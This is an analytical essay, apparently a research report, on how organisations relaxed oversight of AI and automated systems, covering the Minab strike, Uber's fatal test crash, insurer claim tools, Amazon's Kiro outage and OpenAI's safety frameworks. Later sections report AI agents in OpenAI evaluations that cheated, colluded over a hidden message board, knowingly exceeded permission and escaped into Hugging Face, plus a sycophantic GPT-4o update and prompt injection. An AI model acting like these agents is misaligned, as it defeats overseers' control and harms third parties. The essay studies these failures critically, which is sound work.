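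If this is right, the warning system worked and people overrode it to save time, which is closer to a lowered threshold than to fading attention. But three anonymous sources don't prove this, and nobody has said publicly how many targets carried a warning. Information flagged as old may also still be correct. If most targets on the list were flagged, the alerts would have given commanders little help in judging any one site, and checking every site could have delayed the campaign.

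But commanders could have attacked recently verified sites first and left the others for later, instead of checking either everything or nothing. A naval base cannot move, although waiting might have given the people and equipment inside time to leave.

The check might also have been quick. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Suppose that one old target in 1,000 has become a school with 100 children in it, and that half an hour of research would reveal this 80% of the time. Checking all 1,000 targets would take 500 hours and save 80 children on average, or about one child for every six hours of work. These numbers are invented, but the delay would have to do extreme harm to outweigh a benefit of that size.

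### Was AI involved?

Suspicion fell on AI early because US forces had relied on it heavily. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the military had used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Palantir's Maven combines satellite images, radar and other data in one program. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a more limited role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. It also reports that investigators examined whether AI was to blame.

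Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the Minab base had long been on a list compiled by human analysts. Those analysts failed to notice the changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the systems that held the relevant information were not connected.

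Even if no AI tool selected the school, AI could have contributed by increasing the number of targets. Checking 1,000 targets for two hours each takes 2,000 hours, a day's work for 250 people on eight-hour shifts. If software produces the targets in minutes and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less attention. Albergotti describes a worry that reviewers will fail to keep up or give in to pressure to approve strikes they have had no time to vet. Whether this happened at Minab is still disputed.

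Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided this error, because software can compare images and search public records much faster than people can. This is speculation, since nobody is known to have run such a check, but it suggests that commanders who use AI to find targets faster could reduce k when time is short by also using it to look for reasons not to strike.

### An unpublished investigation

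Better images or a connected database might have prevented the missed changes, but commanders who bypass warnings may ignore better information too. A full investigation could show how much each failure contributed.

An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April 2026, according to members of Congress, and Central Command kept it. A US official told CNN that the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CNN's sources were more suspicious, saying that leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows such a strike, and that it had still not begun in early July. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

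Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said he did not think "there can be a conclusive report". In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

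The secrecy also limited what the military could learn. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the details. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use those details to avoid the same mistake.

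## What happened when firms needed AI tools to deliver results?

The Pentagon has kept its investigation of the Minab strike secret, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, has published a detailed account of how Uber removed safeguards from an AI system while expanding its road tests. The evidence about health insurers and Amazon is thinner, and the companies dispute much of it.

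### Uber's test cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although it trained its human operators to watch for them.

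The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber merged the jobs after fitting a tablet that made recording easier, and told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Suppose the second person would have noticed half of the hazards the first one missed. Removing that person would double the number of missed hazards per mile, and using the same staff to drive twice as many miles would then quadruple the total number missed.

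Uber had also limited the car's ability to brake. When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second to verify the danger and give the operator time to act, but did not alert her. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber said it did this because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a real concern. In the previous 18 months, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Unexpected braking would produce this pattern, though the NTSB did not say what caused those crashes. But holding back the brakes is safe only if the operator is watching, and by then Uber relied on a single operator in each car.

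The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber disabled it whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference by changing its radars' frequency.

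Uber could also have caught operators using their phones, because a camera in each car filmed them. Supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Under Uber's disciplinary policy, using a phone while operating a car was grounds for dismissal, but Uber dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

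The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as factors.

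Complacency doesn't quite fit as an explanation, because it usually develops when a system rarely fails. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reported that Uber was having trouble reaching its target of 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo, a competitor, reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California, though on different roads. The Tempe operator had driven the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times, so at 13 miles per intervention she would have stepped in about 63 times. She had good reason to know that the car needed help. Perhaps most of those interventions were minor and taught her that little was at stake, or perhaps she was bored and knew that nobody was checking.

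### Was Uber in a hurry?

The evidence for a deadline comes from journalists, mainly a 2018 investigation by Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. The NTSB did not mention a deadline in any of its findings.

Employees said the leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, the company's new chief executive, would close the unit. The leaders planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and hold a large public demonstration at the end of that year. In November 2017, a product team member asked engineers to allow no more than one "bad experience" per ride in the public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

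The engineers' email gave safety as the reason, though the timing is suggestive. It was an employee who told the reporters that gentler braking might also make the ride smoother. The November request can't explain the switch to one operator, because Uber had made that change in September and October. Some staff were worried about the switch, according to the New York Times account that Matousek summarises in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride*. Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, reports that a leaked email had also warned top managers about frequent accidents.

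Uber's own safety report, published after the crash, is better evidence of production pressure. In it, the company acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The unit had judged its cars by how far they drove without human help, which can discourage operators from taking over when they should. Employees also told Business Insider about bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had ended the practice.

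Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It kept the Volvo braking system on, removed the one-second delay and cut the top speed from 45 mph to 25. At the lower speed, Uber found no increase in false alarms. It also created a separate safety department.

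### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Patients usually expect a doctor to look at their case before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 using a system called PxDx. According to internal spreadsheets, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

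That comes to 100 hours of work. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor on approving the refusals in batches: "We literally click and submit."

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company described PxDx as a way to automatically approve claims that have the correct diagnosis codes. According to The Hospitalist, members who sued Cigna in California in 2023 allege that it failed to give claims the fair and thorough review that state rules require.

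A short review does not prove that a refusal was wrong. If the codes plainly show that a policy does not cover a test, a doctor may have little to add. A congressional letter to Cigna cited a reversal rate of about 80% for refusals that patients appealed to insurers, but that figure covered requests for approval before treatment, not PxDx claims. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. If 5% of patients appealed and 80% of them won, that would show that 4% of all refusals were wrong. Since nobody would have re-examined the other 95%, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

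Cigna had little financial reason to look for wrong refusals, because when a patient does not appeal one, the patient pays and Cigna saves money. The case is weaker evidence about urgency, since the published figures show a very high volume of work but no deadline. Showing that standards drifted would also require knowing how long doctors spent on similar claims before Cigna introduced PxDx.

### UnitedHealth's 1% target

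UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth allegedly gave staff a target for agreeing with an algorithm. The tool, nH Predict, forecast how many days of rehabilitation an older patient would need. The medical news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide.

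One percent of a 20-day forecast is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to a group's average, an employee who gave one patient five extra days would have had to take a total of five days from other patients.

A target like this also hides the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool forecasts 20 days for a patient who needs 30. If the insurer stops paying on day 20 and the patient goes home, the records show a 20-day stay, and the forecast looks perfect. As staff follow the tool more closely, it appears more accurate, and the records become less useful for measuring its real error rate.

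Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. Two of their claims survived the company's motion to dismiss. Those two rest on how UnitedHealthcare, its insurance arm, had described its process for deciding insurance claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The court may therefore have to compare UnitedHealthcare's written standard with its actual practice.

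In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs requested, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The docket of *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) shows that the two sides were still preparing evidence in September. At a hearing that month, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. No court has decided whether the central allegation is true.

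In two reports from June 2026, federal inspectors found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health refused requests for rehabilitation and similar care more often than other insurers, according to Becker's article *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*. Both reports drew attention to naviHealth's role. The higher refusal rates do not show how many refusals were wrong, since other insurers may approve care too readily.

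### Amazon's outages

Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use for its AI coding tool and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A target like this rewards people for using the tool, whether or not they check what it produces.

In December 2025, Amazon engineers let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a service that shows cloud customers their spending. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and the disruption lasted 13 hours, according to four people cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* (2026). Amazon blamed a person who had set access controls wrongly. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

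These explanations are compatible, because an operator who decides what an agent may do without approval also decides how much damage to risk from its mistakes. If someone gave Kiro too much access, that was a human error, and it let an AI tool take a destructive action without anyone stopping it. Neither account shows that the person was in a hurry or trying to meet the adoption goal. Amazon says it has since added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

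Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours in March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Engineers had told the newspaper that job cuts left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages.

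Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that AI was not the cause. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* summarises Amazon as saying that an engineer acted on inaccurate information and that no faulty AI-written code was involved. If that information came from an AI tool, the engineer would still have acted on wrong output without checking it.

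It is unclear whether Amazon tightened its rules for reviewing code. According to the Financial Times, the briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having any such requirement. Perhaps a manager proposed the rule and Amazon did not adopt it.

There is good evidence that Amazon pushed its staff to use AI tools, but not that it lowered a standard to do so. The briefing note described safeguards for some new uses as "not yet fully established". If Amazon's engineers began using these tools before anyone had set a standard for them, then Amazon, unlike NASA, had no existing standard to erode.

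### Weaknesses that attackers have rarely used

In a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the whole industry is drifting in the way Vaughan described at NASA. Willison (2025) quotes the essay's main points in a blog post of the same title. Rehberger is especially concerned with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

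Willison argues that AI companies know a model's output is unreliable, particularly when an attacker can influence what it reads, but increasingly let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong. Companies then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. He wondered whether anyone would care before an attack did serious and highly visible economic harm.

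A clean record is even weaker evidence for an AI agent than it was for the shuttle, because every flight exposed the O-rings to hot gas, while an agent may never have met a malicious page. If an agent has read 10,000 web pages without incident, the method used for the 24 shuttle flights rules out a rate of successful attacks above about 0.03% per page under past conditions. But an agent that would obey half of all hidden instructions would also have a clean record if none of those pages contained any. If attackers then planted instructions on one in 100 of the next 10,000 pages, that agent would obey about 50 of them. Operators can find out how vulnerable an agent is only by testing it with planted instructions.

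Still, accepting a known weakness is not always drift. A company might reasonably let an agent read untrusted pages if the agent can do little damage, or if newer models resist these attacks better. Rehberger argues by analogy and does not measure whether oversight has declined at particular companies. Some of the Claude Code users who turned off permission checks may fit his description.

### Rules, practice and who paid

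| Firm | Target | Rule or practice? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | More test cars and more miles without human help | Changed its rule on two operators; rarely enforced its phone rule | Restored the second operator and added monitoring |
| Cigna | Not established | Practice, according to former doctors; Cigna disputes this | Members sued; any change in review is unclear |
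| UnitedHealth | Stays within 1% of the forecast, reportedly | Practice, allegedly, since the tool was officially a guide | Lawsuit continues; any change in review is unclear |
| Amazon | 80% weekly use of its AI coding tool | Some safeguards were not yet established | Says it added safeguards; denies requiring senior sign-off |

Uber's decision to drop the second operator resembles NASA's waivers because managers made it openly and believed they had a good reason. An auditor comparing the old and new procedures would have seen the change at once, but would have had to watch the camera recordings to find the lapse in enforcing the phone rule. The important evidence about the insurers also concerns what they did in practice, so journalists relied on internal spreadsheets and former employees, and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs fought for internal documents.

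Uber set targets for miles driven without intervention, Amazon for weekly use of a tool, and UnitedHealth reportedly for agreement with a forecast. All three measures can improve when people stop questioning the tool, so a manager who watched only these numbers could have mistaken less scrutiny for progress.

Who bore the loss may help explain how the firms responded. Uber faced a public death, a suspension of its testing in Arizona and a claim from Herzberg's family, which it settled. Amazon could not take orders while its checkout was down. Both firms therefore had a strong self-interest in adding safeguards. When an insurer wrongly refuses care, the patient bears the loss first, and the insurer may never hear about the mistake. Four cases cannot prove that who bore the loss affected the firms' responses, especially since journalists and investigators looked at these firms because something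 had already gone wrong.

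## Do AI developers loosen their own release standards under competition?

Before a firm can misuse an AI tool, the tool's developer must decide that it is good enough to release. Like an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim, the developer bears only part of the harm from a wrong decision, and it may lose ground to rivals with each week of testing. In the break-even formula, competition raises k, and L shrinks to the developer's own share of the loss. If competition raises the cost of delay tenfold and the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it will accept up to a hundred times as much risk without further tests as it would if it had no rivals and bore all the harm.

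That gives developers a motive to loosen their standards, but it doesn't show that they have. The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI, which relaxed some of its written rules in 2025, then adopted much stricter ones in 2026 after its models broke into another company's systems.

### The argument for drift

Barkett and colleagues argue that the four mechanisms behind earlier disasters now operate together at the companies building the most capable AI models. They see production pressure in the commercial race among a few companies and in the rivalry between the United States and China. False assurance arises when a company treats good test scores and an uneventful launch as proof that the model and the tests were sound. Each such launch makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, even though that model is more capable.

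They attribute secrecy to the ordinary division of work. Safety researchers and product managers work in different teams with different incentives, and a warning from one team may not change a decision in the other. They consider weak oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four, because the companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide how to act on the results. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

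The evidence for some of these claims is thin. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has already shifted onto people who urge caution, as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this appeared between 2014 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. Works that old can explain why competitors might cut corners, but they can't show that any of today's companies has done so.

Several safety researchers have left AI companies since 2024 and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety. Some said that standards slipped over a series of launches in which nothing visibly went wrong. They saw the decisions from inside, but people who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of the staff, and they may not know what happened after they left.

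Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun" and that "consistency is not proof". A company that was learning from experience would also have resignations and revise its safety policies. They add that AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and employ many people to study it.

NASA had an original standard for the O-rings, which anyone could have compared with the later ones. But AI companies are young and have few settled standards, so whatever most of them do tends to become the standard. Drift is easiest to look for where a company wrote its rules down early and later changed them.

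### A rule that depends on rivals

OpenAI wrote most of its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. It covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) permits the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

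OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards would prevent less harm after a rival's release. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse OpenAI's model and the safeguards stop 900 of them. If 800 of those 900 can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, the safeguards prevent only 100 misuses instead of 900. They cost as much as before, so a company that weighs costs against benefits would spend less on them.

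But this reasoning can justify a company in weakening its safeguards because a competitor has. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and equally good safeguards. The first to drop its safeguards does real harm, because anyone the other company turns away can now use its model instead. The second company's safeguards then prevent almost nothing, so it can drop them too without adding much to the overall risk. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival is meant to stop this, and the framework mentions avoiding "a race to the bottom". But the promise ties OpenAI's minimum to the conduct of its least careful competitor. If that competitor stopped nobody from misusing its model, OpenAI could keep the promise by stopping one misuser in ten.

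NASA made a similar change when it began comparing each flight with the last one it had accepted instead of with the original design. Unlike NASA's engineers, OpenAI stated in advance what would justify a lower standard and promised to tell the public. OpenAI loosened its written standard by adding this exception, but its August 2026 posts on safeguards announce only stricter ones and give no sign that it has used the exception.

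Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). They also objected that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI explained in the framework that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the risk in other ways, such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning. This may be a sensible division of work, but OpenAI removed persuasion by narrowing the framework's scope, without offering evidence that its models had become less persuasive.

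Other parts of the same revision were stricter. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced a new report on each dangerous model's safeguards and how well they worked. It also made AI's ability to speed up AI research a separate category with its own thresholds.

### Shorter tests

The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it could now improve its models more often and needed tests that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment". It said it had built automated tests for this purpose and would continue to have experts examine some models in depth.

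A shorter review can be as good as a longer one. The length of a review is part of its cost, k, while its value depends on d, the share of faults it catches. A day of automated tests may catch more faults than a month of manual work if the tests cover more cases, but they may also miss any fault that nobody thought to write a test for. An outsider therefore can't tell from the length of the reviews whether OpenAI lowered its standard. They would need to know how many serious faults the old and new reviews each caught.

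A release later the same month shows how a fault of this kind can get through.

### The update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

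The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically complained about flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

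The users' response was poor evidence on this point because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model was likely to do well when OpenAI judged it by the same kind of rating.

Some invented numbers illustrate how informative the testers' unease might have been. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that experts feel uneasy about 40% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. Their unease about an update then raises the chance that it is faulty from 10% to 31%. Suppose also that trial users like 90% of the faulty updates, because flattery pleases them, and 80% of the sound ones. Their approval then raises the chance of a fault slightly further, to 33%, so it should not reassure anyone.

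The testers were somewhat like Thiokol's engineers in that they had a concern but no figures to counter the other side's. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival, so the episode is not clear evidence of competitive pressure. It isn't clear evidence of drift either, because OpenAI had no firm standard for this sort of behaviour to loosen. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for faults such as hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block launches.

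OpenAI later committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious failure on OpenAI's record involved a model it never planned to release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

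OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened. Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. AI agents working on them looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They shared what they found on a message board they had improvised, although most were supposed to be working alone. Some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their permission and carried on, while others refused to take part.

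OpenAI had run these tests without many of the protections it gives its customers. It had a good reason to leave some of them out. Under the 2025 framework, evaluators should use versions of a model that almost never refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get the model to do. But a monitor that watches for agents leaving the test environment need not interfere with the measurement. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

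OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors available in July might have done worse, since OpenAI refined its methods with hindsight during the investigation.

An earlier warning came in late May, when one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared internal service. The leaders who handled it did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Staff fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the evaluations, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. OpenAI's security systems raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

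### Was this accepted practice?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, conclude that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the incident. They say AI companies operate with a "move fast and break things" attitude, and admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also think controlling more capable agents will need methods that nobody has developed yet, so carelessness is only part of the problem.

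*Deviant Machines* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the British government's AI security institute, all ran cyberattack evaluations without the safeguards used in products. AISI did so by design. This fits the worry that common practice becomes the standard in a young industry, since a company that compared its tests with its peers' would have seen nothing unusual.

But *Deviant Machines* treats normalization of deviance as only a hypothesis here. One episode at each organisation cannot show that people repeatedly noticed a fault and accepted it, as happened with the O-rings. The late-May warning looks more like structural secrecy, because leaders who did not understand what the agents were doing could not have decided it was acceptable. The team that saw the behaviour may have grown used to it or may have failed to see where it could lead, and OpenAI's account does not show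 which.

Outsiders have had limited opportunity to find out. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, report that the three spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their task was to understand how the models had behaved. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that OpenAI set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warning in May and the July outage. The public depends largely on OpenAI to learn what its managers knew and why they resumed the tests.

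The incident is good evidence of weak scrutiny inside the company, but it shows little about the cause, because OpenAI does not say that anyone restarted the evaluations to meet a deadline or keep up with a competitor.

### What OpenAI tightened

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

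Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In June, OpenAI had either decided that monitoring the evaluations that went wrong wasn't worth this cost or not considered it. After the incident, it had reason to raise its estimates of both p, the chance that an agent misbehaves, and L, the damage that would follow. Under the break-even rule, these higher estimates could justify a check that had seemed too expensive at the same price.

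One of the new rules also reverses the burden of proof. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On the night before Challenger's last launch, similar uncertainty counted in favour of going ahead.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) took the same approach further. It argued that companies should have to present structured evidence of safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration, so this was not yet a firm standard. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

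Embarrassment over the incident explains some of OpenAI's changes, but others responded to a new model that had no part in it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

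It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its written rule. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed Astra's development but continued some training and evaluation under the new controls. It may have interpreted the rule more loosely just when following it became a burden. But in August OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and the rule allowed work to resume once the safeguards were specified. To judge compliance, an outsider would need to know when OpenAI specified those safeguards and what work it allowed before then.

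OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, it considered the original version obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A written standard can become too weak without anyone loosening it if a company's models improve faster than the company revises the standard.

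Urgency gave OpenAI a reason to release sooner and a reason to finish its safeguards sooner. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that there was an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly because other developers would soon have similar models.

### What employees fear

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. The sources say the models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

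Employees who knew what releasing the models could mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These warnings were about future decisions, and the article does not describe a particular release that executives approved against the results of safety tests. It says both companies were struggling to make their best models safe enough to release, which implies that neither had given up its standards.

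OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. *Deviant Machines* reports that Anthropic also restarted a training run after finding that a bug had trained an early version of a model on misbehaviour. It adds that Anthropic's checks before release had failed to flag the behaviour that later caused trouble in its cyberattack tests.

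Some people at the companies would like to keep the most capable models for internal use. This would satisfy even a very strict release standard, but Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, since the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. If competition pressures companies to release models, it also gives them a reason to use unreleased models in their own research, where outsiders are much less likely to notice a lapse.

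### Which standards moved

OpenAI's record contains movement in both directions.

| Standard at OpenAI | Change | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model | Looser in writing since April 2025 | Whether OpenAI would use the exception under pressure |
| Tests for persuasion | No longer part of the framework since April 2025 | How much testing continues elsewhere |
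| Length of safety reviews | Reportedly much shorter by April 2025 | Whether the newer tests catch as many faults |
| Flattery, deception and similar behaviour | Grounds for blocking a launch since May 2025 | How strong a doubt has to be to stop one |
| Monitoring of internal training and tests | Much stricter since July 2026 | How reliably staff stop work after an alert |

The exception for rivals is the only one of these changes that OpenAI explicitly tied to what a competitor might do. It supports part of Barkett and colleagues' case, because competition has affected a written safety standard. But it is not evidence of the repeated steps in their model, in which each accepted fault becomes the starting point for accepting a larger one.

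The stricter rules of 2026 came while competition was still intense, so competition does not always lead developers to loosen their standards. But most of those rules came after a failure that OpenAI could not ignore. It is unknown whether the company would have added the extra monitoring without that failure, or whether it will keep the monitoring if it finds nothing serious for a few years.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its rivals. Its leaders proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, while defending competition as a source of progress and a check on the concentration of power. Shared standards would weaken the case for the 2025 exception, because a company has less reason to lower its safeguards if its rivals must keep the same ones.

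## When is accepting more AI error the right decision?

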